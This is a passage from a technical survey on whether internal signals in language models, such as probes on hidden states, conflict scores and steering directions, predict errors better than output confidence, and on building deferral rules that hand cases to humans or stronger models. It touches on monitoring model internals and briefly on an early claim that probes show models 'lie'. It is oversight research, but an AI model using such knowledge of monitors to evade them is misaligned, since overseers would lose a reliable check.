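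Steering the models along the direction also changed their behaviour. With a strong push toward unanswerability, they abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. With a strong push the other way, the rates fell to 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction is useful for detecting unanswerable questions, but steering along it is far too blunt to control when the models abstain. The selection method also accounts for part of the steering effect, since Lavi and colleagues chose among candidate directions by how much each raised the probability of the word "unanswerable".

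Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, extracted a single direction from three kinds of unanswerable question: questions with missing evidence, questions with false premises, and unsolvable mathematics problems. Steering along this direction made three models abstain on 78% to 100% of similar questions they had previously answered. The rate was 88% to 93% on ordinary trivia questions, which were not used to extract the direction.

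Some of these abstentions were errors. One trivia question asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The answer is Cleopatra, but the steered Llama model replied that there was no record of such a person. Lim and colleagues count this as abstention because the reply rejects the question. A reviewer who received this reply with the case would start from a false statement, which is worse than starting from "I don't know".

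*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) found the same gap in models that read both pictures and text. Their deeper hidden states clearly distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, but this information often does not affect what the models write. The paper's method turns this information into an explicit choice between answering and abstaining, then makes the reply follow that choice. This improved both the decisions and the content of the replies without causing excessive refusals.

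The gap between judgement and action also appears in behaviour alone. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested agents on questions about real events that nobody could predict. The agents could judge that a question was unknowable and still commit to an answer when the prompt contained fabricated evidence. Adding a single instruction brought their actions back in line with their judgement. Developers should probably try that before building anything that reads hidden states, since it also works on models available only through an API.

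How well an internal signal works depends on why the question has no answer. *Dr. No* (2026) steered sparse autoencoder features, mostly in the later layers, that separate questions the model should answer from those on which it should abstain. Steering helped more when the picture, the question and the options contradicted one another than when only the correct option was missing. The features also transferred well to mathematics problems with inconsistent or incomplete conditions, but not to questions that require several documents. In those questions, the model must combine the available facts before it becomes apparent that one is missing, so a monitor that reads the hidden states only once, at the end of the prompt, may miss the gap.

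## Comparisons between internal conflict and output confidence

Recognising unanswerable questions is useful, but most questions have an answer. For these, the deferral rule needs *p*, the probability that the model is right. Output confidence already gives an estimate of *p* with almost no extra computation, so a measure of internal conflict is useful only if it improves that estimate for the same answers.

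Few studies have compared output confidence with anything resembling internal conflict, but many more have trained probes to predict errors from hidden states. The probe results are relevant because a probe can use conflict along with any other information in those states. If adding a well-trained probe to output confidence doesn't improve error prediction, adding a conflict score from the same hidden states probably won't either.

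### What hidden states could add

A model computes its output probabilities from the hidden state that the last layer leaves at the last position. Let *H* be that hidden state, *C* any confidence score computed from the probabilities, and *Y* whether the answer is correct. Since *C* depends only on *H*, a result called the data processing inequality gives

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *H*)

where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. So the full hidden state holds at least as much information about correctness as any confidence score.

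The toy model shows how the score can hold less information than the vector. Canberra's lead over Sydney is the first entry of the vector minus the second, so the vectors (3.5, 0) and (4.5, 1) both give Canberra a probability of 0.97. If answers from vectors like the first were right 98% of the time and answers from vectors like the second only 70%, the probabilities would not show the difference, but a probe could find it. A real model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its hidden state, so the full list of logits nearly determines the vector. Most of the loss of information happens when a developer reduces that list to a single number. Earlier layers may also hold information that later layers cancel, as in the late switch.

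This does not favour any particular internal score, because a conflict score also reduces the hidden states to one number and can easily discard more relevant information than the leading probability does. The inequality also assumes the best possible use of the hidden states, whereas a probe may have only a few hundred labelled answers from which to learn which of several thousand values matter.

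A model's hidden states may also lack information about whether its answer is correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that hidden states must encode the model's decision to refuse, because they produce it, but need not encode whether an answer is true. In that study, using hidden states improved the accuracy of predicting correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over simple features of the prompt.

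In some tasks the output margin may already be close to the best signal available. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) drew on a theory from neuroscience in which a choice between two options depends on a single noisy quantity, the balance of evidence. Its sign determines the choice and its size determines the probability of being right, so nothing else in the system could improve the estimate of that probability. They tested whether the output margin, measured as the logit gap between two answers, behaves like this quantity in models that process images. When Qwen 2.5 7B judged which of two patches had the higher contrast, the gap predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.864 for the image's objective difficulty. Among equally difficult images, answers with larger gaps were also more often correct.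 In complex visual reasoning, the gap still predicted correctness beyond difficulty, but the results no longer showed the full pattern the theory predicts, so internal signals may help more there.

### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test scores both signals on the same answers, gives output confidence as much training and tuning as the internal signal, and measures what the internal signal adds once confidence is already in the prediction. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, define the last part as

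gain = AUROC(output signals + hidden states) − AUROC(output signals)

A score's AUROC doesn't show whether it adds information to another score. Squaring a confidence score adds no information and leaves its AUROC unchanged, but two different scores with the same AUROC can catch different errors. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a probe on a Qwen model and the entropy of the model's first token were almost equally good at predicting whether any of six answers to a question was correct, with AUROCs of 0.877 and 0.879. Combining them raised the AUROC by 0.07.

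An early dispute shows why equal training matters. By 2022, researchers had noticed that probes judged factual statements slightly more accurately than the models' own outputs did, and some took this to mean that models "lie". *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. The probes were more accurate in all six combinations of model and question set, by 0.7 to 20.6 points, but on two of the three sets it was rare for the probe to be confidently right while the output was confidently wrong. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers. Averaging the probe's and the model's probabilities beat the probe alone in four of the six combinations, so each corrected some of the other's errors.

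The probes had also been trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its outputs scored 6.9 and 4.0 points higher than the probe on two sets and 1.7 points lower on the third. Part of what looked like hidden knowledge in the models therefore came from training the probes.

Many comparisons still use weak baselines. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that probes beat the best sampling-based detector by at least 0.367 in AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. On one of those datasets, the sampling-based detectors were close to chance, so beating them there is little evidence that probes would beat a good confidence score. *PARALLAX* (2026), which examines flaws in how researchers build such benchmarks, includes a stronger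 baseline, a classifier trained on how token log-probabilities vary over a response. This classifier needs no hidden states and adds only 2 milliseconds.

The choice of confidence score matters too, because a model's stated confidence often tracks its readiness to answer more closely than its accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* separates stated confidence from calibrated token probability by predicting the first from the second and scoring only the part left unexplained, then doing the reverse. The same procedure would work for a conflict score.

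### Feature rivalry

*Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, May 2026) contains the most direct comparison between competition inside a network and output confidence. Harshavardhan calls two features rivals if their activity is negatively correlated, so that one tends to be low when the other is high. The idea is that an uncertain model activates several competing concepts, which suppress one another. The experiments use Gemma-2-2B, a small model with publicly available sparse autoencoders, and PopQA, a set of short factual questions.

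Harshavardhan first divided the questions by how much the model's answers varied. For each question, the model gave 20 answers, and the score was the normalised entropy of their first words:

*H* = −(1 / log 20) Σ *p*(*w*) log *p*(*w*)

where *p*(*w*) is the share of answers that begin with the word *w*. It is 0 if all 20 begin with the same word and 1 if they all differ. Two hundred questions with scores above 0.7 formed the ambiguous group, and 200 with scores below 0.5 formed the unambiguous one.

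This split is poorly suited to studying conflict between two answers. If ten answers begin with "Canberra" and ten with "Sydney", the entropy is 1 bit out of a possible 4.32, which gives a score of 0.23, so an even two-way contest counts as unambiguous. A score above 0.7 requires as much entropy as more than eight equally likely first words would produce. The ambiguous group therefore contains questions whose answers are spread across many first words, and any close two-way contests are in the other group.

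Harshavardhan then computed the correlations between up to 300 active features at every second layer, across the questions in each group. The rivalry score is the 5th percentile of these correlations, and a more negative value means stronger rivalry. Rivalry was significantly stronger in the ambiguous group at two of the 13 layers, layer 0 (*p* = 5.3 × 10⁻²⁶) and layer 12 (*p* = 5.8 × 10⁻⁵).

Those *p*-values are far too small. The test treats the 44,850 pairs formed by 300 features as independent observations, but each feature belongs to 299 pairs, and all the correlations in a group come from the same 200 questions. The layer 0 result may also reflect little more than the questions' wording, because the network has barely begun to process them at that layer.

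A negative correlation between two features also doesn't show that any question has two strong candidate answers. If a Canberra feature were active on half the questions and a Sydney feature on the other half, their correlation would be −1, the strongest rivalry possible, even though no question would activate both. The study doesn't establish that the rival features represent answers.

Harshavardhan tested whether rivalry affects the output by taking the 20 strongest pairs of rival features at layer 10, subtracting one feature's direction from the other's, and adding the difference to the hidden state at the last token. On ambiguous questions, this changed the output in 20% of cases, compared with 14% for a random direction. The difference had a larger effect than the random direction in 15 of the 20 pairs. At four times the strength, this advantage weakened because large changes in any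 direction disrupted the output. The measure counted every change in the output, including changes unrelated to swapping one candidate for another.

The last experiment tested whether rivalry predicts correct answers. It needed a new measure, because a correlation across questions can't be computed for a single question. Harshavardhan took the 50 most active features at layer 10 and computed how strongly their directions pointed away from one another, again using the 5th percentile. On the 400 questions, this score predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the probability of the top token.

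Output confidence won clearly, but rivalry could still add to it, and the study doesn't combine the two. A rough calculation suggests how much. Assume that each score follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, and that the two scores are otherwise independent. The AUROCs of 0.689 and 0.808 then correspond to 0.49 and 0.87 on a standard normal scale, and the best combination has

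√(0.49² + 0.87²) ≈ 1.00

which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.84, a gain of about 0.03. The real gain is probably smaller. Half the questions had very varied answers and half had fairly consistent ones, so both scores could succeed partly by telling the same two groups apart. Harshavardhan presents the rivalry score mainly as interpretable, and acknowledges that one model, one dataset and 400 questions are a narrow basis.

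### Disagreement between two copies of a model

Another way to look for conflict is to disturb the model slightly and see whether its answer changes. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, is one such disturbance. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) compared an 8-bit copy of a small model with lower-bit copies on the same 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 6-bit copy was the most useful for comparison, and the disagreement score was 1 minus the probability that the 6-bit copy gave to the 8-bit copy's answer. This score measures how easily an answer is disturbed, which is at best an indirect sign of conflict.

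They also moved each answer option along by one position and asked the 8-bit copy again. The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors on questions set aside for testing.

| Signal | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy of the answer | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Disagreement between copies | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Confidence scores and disagreement between copies | 0.691 | 0.770 |
| Disagreement after reordering options | 0.732 | 0.809 |
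| Confidence scores and disagreement after reordering | 0.742 | 0.815 |

Disagreement between copies matched entropy, but combining the two improved on entropy alone by only 0.009 and 0.003. In the smaller model, the two measures ranked the questions in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.832. The small gain seems to be real, because it vanished when Khan and T shuffled the disagreement scores among questions from the same task with similar entropy. Adding random noise to the weights was about as informative as rounding them, so the signal doesn't seem to depend on quantisation itself. A heavily damaged 3-bit copy was misleading because, by one measure, it disagreed most with answers that were likely to be right.

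Reordering helped much more, and its rank correlation with entropy was only 0.472. It also helped detect confident errors, which a confidence threshold would miss. Among the smaller model's most confident third of answers, 29.5% were wrong, and reordering distinguished these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.755, against 0.673 for entropy. Reordering requires one extra run of the model and no access to hidden states. A proposed conflict monitor for multiple-choice questions should have to outperform reordering.

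### Detecting a wrong premise without predicting the error

A monitor that detects contradictions almost perfectly can still be useless for predicting errors. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems with a wrong result in an earlier step, such as a sum where the numbers should have been multiplied. Probes distinguished these problems from correct ones with AUROCs above 0.98 in all four models, one of which the researchers also tested with extended reasoning.

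Goel and colleagues then used the same probes to predict which wrong results would lead to a wrong final answer. The AUROCs fell to between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. When they regenerated the corrupted step before the model continued, the probe raised an alarm on between 32% and 39% of problems, down from almost all, but accuracy didn't improve. The probe evidently detected something about the input that usually didn't decide the outcome. Tang and colleagues' distinction between a conflict that exists and one that influences the reasoning applies here too.

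Output confidence did no better. For the two Llama models, a score based on token log-probabilities predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.42. When asked to state their confidence, the models mostly gave extreme values, and the answers with the highest and lowest confidence were wrong about equally often.

The failure scores are imprecise because few failures were possible. Goel and colleagues counted a failure only when the model solved the clean version of a problem but missed the corrupted one, and the standard models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems. The probes had also learned to detect corruption rather than failure, so a probe trained on failures might do better. Even so, a deferral rule using the original probe would send nearly every corrupted problem to humans, whether or not the model would have solved it.

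### Where output confidence does most of the work

Li and colleagues came closest to the fair test. They trained a separate classifier on each of five kinds of output signal: the answer itself, its length and format, its full wording, token probabilities together with agreement between repeated samples, and the text of the question. They then trained another classifier to combine the scores, with and without the score from a classifier trained on the hidden states.

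In one task, models had to recall catalogue numbers for hacking techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that doesn't exist. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors.

| Model and task | Output signals | Hidden states | Both | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
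| Llama-3.1-8B, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The hidden states performed best on their own at detecting invented catalogue numbers, but they added least to the output signals there. For Qwen, the catalogue number alone detected invented numbers with an AUROC of 0.983, probably in part because the same numbers appeared in the training and test data. The gains were larger on multiple choice, though Llama's fell from 0.060 to 0.039 once the output signals included its full written response. Dropping the token probabilities and sampling scores increased the apparent value of the hidden states but made the combined detector worse. A large gain can therefore mean only that the baseline left out useful output signals.

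In simpler comparisons, output confidence often outperforms internal signals. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that confidence did better than a probe in six of the seven models with at least 410 million parameters. In Pythia-6.9B, the AUROCs were 0.761 for confidence and 0.660 for the probe. In the abstention experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma's output confidence slightly outperformed probes (0.62 against 0.59). Kim and colleagues found that settling late on an answer was only weakly related to error.

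Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, tested models that write code by diffusion, filling in and revising a partly blank program over several rounds. A wrong choice can still change in a later round, so the hidden states might contain early signs of trouble. The researchers compared passing and failing attempts at the same programming problem. In DiffuCoder-7B, the hidden-state probe had an AUROC of 0.842 and the best confidence score had 0.838, based on only 19 problems. In Qwen2.5-Coder, which does not use diffusion, confidence did better, with 0.703 to the probe's 0.677. They picked the probe's layer using the same attempts on which they scored it, so even these figures overstate the probe's performance.

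### Confident errors

The clearest gains come from answers that look certain. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) gave three models excerpts from company filings and asked them questions that require a calculation, such as a growth rate. The models answered with a number after writing out their reasoning. Wang then repeated each question eight times and called an answer confident if all eight repeats matched it. On FinQA, the larger of two datasets, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

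The output signals were token log-probabilities and P(True), the probability the model assigns to "true" when a second prompt asks whether its own answer is correct. Wang also trained a classifier on the same labelled answers as the probe to combine these signals. The table gives AUROCs among the confident FinQA answers.

| Model | Best single output signal | Combined output signals | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
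| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

Choosing answers with eight matching repeats removes much of the variation in confidence, which puts the output signals at a disadvantage, though a monitor for confident errors would face the same problem. A better reason for caution is that a probe on an untrained, randomly initialised copy of Qwen3-8B reached 0.625 in a pilot test by using surface features of the text, so the baseline for a useful signal is about 0.625 rather than 0.5.

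The gain was smaller over all answers, confident or not. Adding the probe to the combined output signals raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.09 on FinQA and by 0.01 to 0.02 on TAT-QA, which has shorter questions. When FinQA answers were ranked by the probe, reviewing the top 20% caught 45% of Qwen's errors, compared with 38% when they were ranked by the combined output signals. About 68% of the reviewed answers would be wrong under the probe's ranking, compared with 57% under the other. For Llama, both rankings caught 38% of the errors.

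The probe did best on answers where the model used the right figures but the wrong operation, or got the sign wrong. A model that subtracts in the wrong order might well represent both results, but Wang didn't look for a second answer. Training the probe on one dataset and testing it on the other lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, typically to below that of the output signals. An insurer would need labelled errors from its own claims to train a probe.

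*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found a similar pattern across 15 models on the half of the items where each model was most confident. On TruthfulQA, where 39% of those answers were wrong, the probe's median lead over output confidence was 0.18 or 0.30, depending on the kind of probe. On three other datasets, 17% to 26% of the confident answers were wrong, and the median leads ranged from 0.008 to 0.116. Because TruthfulQA draws on popular falsehoods, true and false candidates could plausibly compete on its questions. The probe results can't confirm this, because the probes were only trained to separate true from false.

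Probes also do better than entropy when the answers include abstentions. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the probe led by 0.09 to 0.37 in this setting, and entropy was close to or below chance in two of three models. Entropy can be low even when a model abstains, because the model can give the first word of "I don't know" a very high probability. The classifier built on the commit-abstain circuit also beat the output margin at recognising unanswerable questions. Neither result does much to help detect wrong answers to ordinary questions.

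### Question difficulty

A probe that predicts errors may be detecting only that some questions are hard. Wang's results leave this possibility open, since a probe that read the hidden state after the question but before the model began its answer recovered most of the advantage. Wang didn't test the natural comparison, a classifier that reads only the question.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did include difficulty. The study uses Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The main task is a set of logic puzzles in which the model must work out from stated facts and rules whether a claim is true, false or impossible to determine. Kirin read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. A probe on these states predicted whether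 the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the same 48 tokens.

Most of that gap disappeared on a second set of 1,164 questions, where Kirin added facts about each question, such as its length and number of proof steps, to the baseline. The baseline then had an AUROC of 0.681, nearly the same as the 0.683 for the hidden states. Combining the two gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, but the 95% interval (−0.006 to 0.109) includes zero.

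Difficulty is a good reason to defer to a human. But if a question's length and the number of rules it involves predict errors as well as the hidden states do, a developer can use those measures instead of the hidden states.

Comparing two answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. Kirin's probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, against 52% for the baseline. However, a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens reached 72%, so much of the signal was visible in the text. The signal also depended on timing. In most pairs the wrong answer came earlier than the right one, and the probe was correct in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the rest. It seems to have detected that the model was about to answer too soon, which is nearly the opposite of a long conflict between candidate answers. On school mathematics problems, the probe picked the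 correct answer in 53% of pairs, too close to chance to show an effect.

Probes can also track a model's commitment to an answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe on the first answer in a conversation, then applied it without refitting after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output tracked whichever answer the model kept.

The remaining alternative to a probe is to sample several answers and measure how much they agree. In Kirin's experiment, the early probe added no measurable information once the model had finished several attempts at a question and their agreement was known. In Wang's data, agreement among eight repeated answers beat the probe in three of the six combinations of model and dataset and did worse in the other three. This method also requires eight more answers, whereas a probe adds almost no computation.

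## Building and training a deferral rule on internal signals

A deferral rule has to turn a score that ranks errors above correct answers into a decision about each case. A developer can do this in three broad ways: leave the model unchanged and compare the score with a threshold, train a separate classifier on the hidden states, or train the model itself to defer. Training the model is the most intrusive option and can also change the signal that the rule depends on.

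### A threshold outside the model

The easiest way to set a threshold is to state it in the prompt, but models mostly don't apply it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 points, when it should have increased it. Telling the models the probability that an answer was correct barely helped. They scored 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly).

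Moon then moved the threshold outside the model. The model answered every question and judged whether its answer was true. A separate step recalibrated that judgement on labelled questions and kept only the answers above the threshold, so raising the threshold could never lead to more answers. This clearly beat the abstention line at a threshold of 0.5 when the labelled and test questions came from the same source, but it did worse than the abstention line at 0.75 when it was calibrated on one dataset and tested on another. An external threshold makes the rule consistent, but the estimate of *p* still has to be calibrated for the kind of questions being asked.

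### Comparing an agent's state with its past failures

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) applies an external threshold to hidden states in agents that operate a computer by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. A small open model starts each task and, when failure looks likely, hands it to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, without involving a person.

They first let the small model attempt 99 reference tasks without help and stored its final-layer hidden states in two banks. One bank holds the state at the end of each task's prompt, labelled by whether the task succeeded. The other holds the state at the end of each action, labelled by whether that part of the task succeeded. (A planner, also run on Opus 5, splits each task into parts and checks them against screenshots.) The score for a new hidden state *h* is

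*u*(*h*) = *d*²(*h*, successes) − *d*²(*h*, failures)

where *d* is the distance to the average state of each group. It is a Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions in which the states normally vary a lot. A higher *u* means that the state is closer to past failures.

Suppose a state is a single number, successes average 0, failures average 2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. A state at 1.5 then scores 1.5² − 0.5² = 2. If both groups follow bell curves and half the tasks fail, the log-odds of failure are *u*/2, so a score of 2 means a 73% chance of failing. Because the squared terms in *h* cancel, the score is a linear probe, and fitting it takes only averages and covariances.

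Wang and colleagues set the thresholds by budget. They aimed to escalate a quarter of tasks at the start and a third of the rest along the way:

0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.50

The first threshold is the score that a quarter of the reference tasks exceed. The second is based on each remaining task's highest score across its steps, because a single high score triggers the handover. A threshold based on individual steps would cause far too many handovers. If each step had an independent 5% chance of exceeding it, 64% of 20-step tasks would be handed over.

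A budget suits an organisation with a fixed number of reviewers, but unlike the cost rule *p* < *h* − *k*/*L*, a 50% budget hands over half the tasks whether 10% or 90% of them would be worth handing over. The share handed over matches the budget only if new tasks resemble the reference tasks, and the actual share ranged from 43% to 64%.

The test used 262 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work in ordinary desktop software. The random baseline escalated almost the same share of tasks.

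| Small model | Tasks escalated | Success alone | Random escalation | LEASH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EvoCUA-8B | 45% | 42.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 64% | 37.4% | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Nemotron-3 | 43% | 45.0% | 55.4% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 51.9% | 63.3% | 69.9% |

Opus 5 alone succeeded on 72.9% of tasks at $0.51 each, so LEASH with Qwen3.5 matched it at $0.41.

Choosing the right tasks to hand over explains only part of these gains. After a handover, the small model still computes the action it would have taken at every third step, and if its hidden state then scores high, Opus must reconsider its next action. Without this oversight, success with Qwen3.5 was 67.9%, about 6 points above random escalation instead of 12. Some of those 6 points may come from the planner, which on its own raised the small model's success from 37.4% to 41.2%.

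The score is a modest predictor. Wang and colleagues compared it with the best of several output-probability scores for two of the models. Before the task began, it did better for Nemotron (AUROC 0.749 against 0.575) but worse for Qwen3.8 (0.600 against 0.671). During the task, it did better for both Nemotron (0.609 against 0.488) and Qwen3.8 (0.575 against 0.540). In an earlier check, its AUROC had reached 0.997, but only because steps from the same task were in both the training and the test data. Anyone building such a score should put all of a task's steps in one or the other.

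A signal this weak can still improve results when the helper is much better than the model, as Opus was here. A human reviewer who is only slightly more accurate than the model would need a much better signal. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the bell-curve assumption holds, no other rule using the same hidden state at the start of a task catches more failures for the same budget. But catching a failure improves the result only if the helper can fix it, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both models may fail on some tasks. On the 31 tasks where the oversight intervened, Opus working alone had succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 75% on the other escalated tasks.

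A customer can't read the hidden states of a rented model, but that last comparison suggests that a small open model following the same task may indicate where the rented one will struggle. Neither use of the score measures internal conflict, since a state can resemble past failures because the software is unfamiliar, even if no two actions are competing.

### Choosing between memory and a document

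*Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a rule about competing answers. Its system, SABER, answers each question twice, once from the model's memory and once from a retrieved document, and estimates separately whether each answer is right. SABER trains only two small predictors and leaves the language model frozen.

The predictors read three kinds of hidden state. One comes from the question alone. For the other two, the model writes three chains of reasoning from memory and three from the document, then rereads each chain and judges it. SABER averages the hidden states over the chains for each source. To get labels, Zhu and colleagues ran each of four models on about 69,000 pairs of questions and documents and checked both answers. The decision then depends on which estimates exceed a threshold, normally 0.5:

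| Memory answer | Document answer | SABER's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above | Below | Memory |
| Below | Above | Document |
| Above | Above | Whichever has the higher estimate |
| Below | Below | Abstain |

In the tests with abstention, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and an abstention earned 0. With Llama-3.1-8B, SABER answered 65% of questions and got 16% of those wrong, averaging 0.44 points per question. The best alternative answered 60%, got 29% of those wrong and averaged 0.25.

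The alternatives relied on telling the model it could say "I don't know", so this result doesn't show that hidden states beat a calibrated output score. Only the tests without abstention include a method that compares the token probabilities of the two answers. In those tests, SABER was 0.4 to 16.4 points more accurate than that method with Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the dataset. But the token-probability method is a simple heuristic, while SABER learned from a large set of labelled cases. SABER also needs six chains of reasoning per question, plus a second pass over each.

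SABER abstains when both answers look weak, but not simply because they conflict. Suppose memory gives Paris, with an estimated 0.80 chance of being right, and the document gives New York, with 0.81. SABER answers New York. But if the question has only one right answer, two different answers can't both be more likely right than wrong, so at least one estimate must be mistaken. A deferral rule could send these cases to a person, but SABER doesn't have one.

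### Learning to defer

SABER's predictors estimate whether the model is right, and the classifier built on the commit-abstain circuit estimates whether a question is answerable. Neither considers whether a person would do better. A method called learning to defer does, by training a model together with a selector, or deferral head, that decides who handles each case. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, give the standard objective, which is to minimise the average of

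- 1 if the model handles the case and is wrong, and 0 if it is right
- 1 + *δ* if the person handles the case and is wrong, and *δ* if the person is right

where *δ* is the cost of asking. Minimising this average leads back to the earlier cost rule, with *δ* in place of *k*/*L*, so the selector should defer when

*p* < *h* − *δ*

Unlike a fixed threshold, a trained selector can let *h*, the probability that a reviewer is right, vary from case to case. From examples of people's decisions, it can learn, for example, that reviewers are right 85% of the time on one kind of claim and 65% on another. The developer therefore needs human answers to the training cases, and the rule may go out of date as reviewers' reliability changes.

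Training can't minimise this objective directly, because each case's cost jumps between fixed values and a small change in the model usually leaves it unchanged. Researchers use a smooth substitute instead. One version lets the selector's output *s* vary between 0 and 1 and minimises

(1 − *s*) × (the model's log loss) + *s* × (the person's log loss)

where log loss is a penalty that grows as the probability given to the correct answer shrinks.

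*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) compares a person with an ideal model that knows the true probability of each answer given its input. The person can beat that model only with information it lacks. For example, if a model's hidden states strongly represent two diagnoses for an X-ray, a doctor who sees only the same image may find it equally ambiguous, while a doctor who has examined the patient may be able to settle the question. Real models fall short of the ideal, so people can sometimes help without extra information, but strong conflict alone doesn't show that they will.

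### Asking for information instead of a decision

Handing the whole decision to a person can waste useful information the model has. Pugnana and colleagues show this with an example in which two yes-or-no facts determine which of four labels is correct. The model is given one fact and the person the other, so each is right half the time. A selector that uses only the model's fact can't raise accuracy above half, however it divides the cases between them, although someone with both facts would always be right.

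Their alternative, learning to ask, trains a second predictor that takes a person's input along with the original data. Within a budget, the system asks the person about the cases where their input is expected to reduce the loss most. The model still makes the final decision, so this is consultation rather than deferral.

An experiment comparing learning to ask with learning to defer used about 4,400 chest X-rays that at least three physicians had each checked for four conditions. A simulated expert based its opinion on the physicians' votes. When the expert gave only a verdict of healthy or not healthy, the two methods did about equally well, and both barely beat the expert alone. Learning to ask was up to about 5% more accurate than learning to defer when the expert instead gave the share of physicians who had seen each condition. However, the system consulted the expert on 90% of the images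 to achieve that gain, and it had to consult the expert on at least 95% to beat both the expert alone and the model alone. It therefore saved very little of the expert's time, and the most useful input combined several physicians' opinions, which a single reviewer couldn't provide.

In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) keep the expert's answer but learn to correct it. Suppose a weather forecaster's predictions are 3 degrees too high on average, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Their average squared error is 3² + 1² = 10, so a system whose own average squared error is 4 shouldn't pay for the forecast. Subtracting 3 degrees from each forecast reduces its average squared error to 1, which makes it worth a fee of up to 3, measured in the same units as the error.

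Montreuil and colleagues' system learns to correct experts' answers as cases arrive. Early corrections are poor and make the expert look useless, so the system may stop consulting the expert and never collect the evidence that would show otherwise. The method avoids this by favouring experts whose corrected answers could still turn out to be good. On four streams of test data, it cost less, including fees, than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. A deferral rule that keeps learning in use could have the same problem. If it stops sending one kind of claim to people, it gets no more evidence about how well people handle those claims.

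A selector could take a conflict score as one of its inputs and learn during training how much weight to give it. A brief search of papers posted since June 2025 found no system trained to defer to people using such a score.

### The threshold that a reward creates

A developer can also train the model itself to defer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many cases, and training makes the replies that earn a high reward more likely. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −*c* and deferring earns −*d*. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns on average

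*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* = *p*(1 + *c*) − *c*

Answering is better than deferring when this exceeds −*d*, which means

*p* > (*c* − *d*)/(1 + *c*)

With *c* = 4 and *d* = 0.2, the threshold is 3.8/5 = 0.76. At that probability, answering scores 0.76 − 0.24 × 4 = −0.2 on average, the same as deferring. If wrong answers and deferrals both score 0, as under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess.

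The deferral cost *d* has to stand for everything that happens after the handover. Take the earlier reviewer, who is right 85% of the time and whose time costs a tenth as much as an error. A wrong answer is 5 points worse than a right one here, so a review costs 0.5, and deferring earns on average

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 − 0.5 = −0.25

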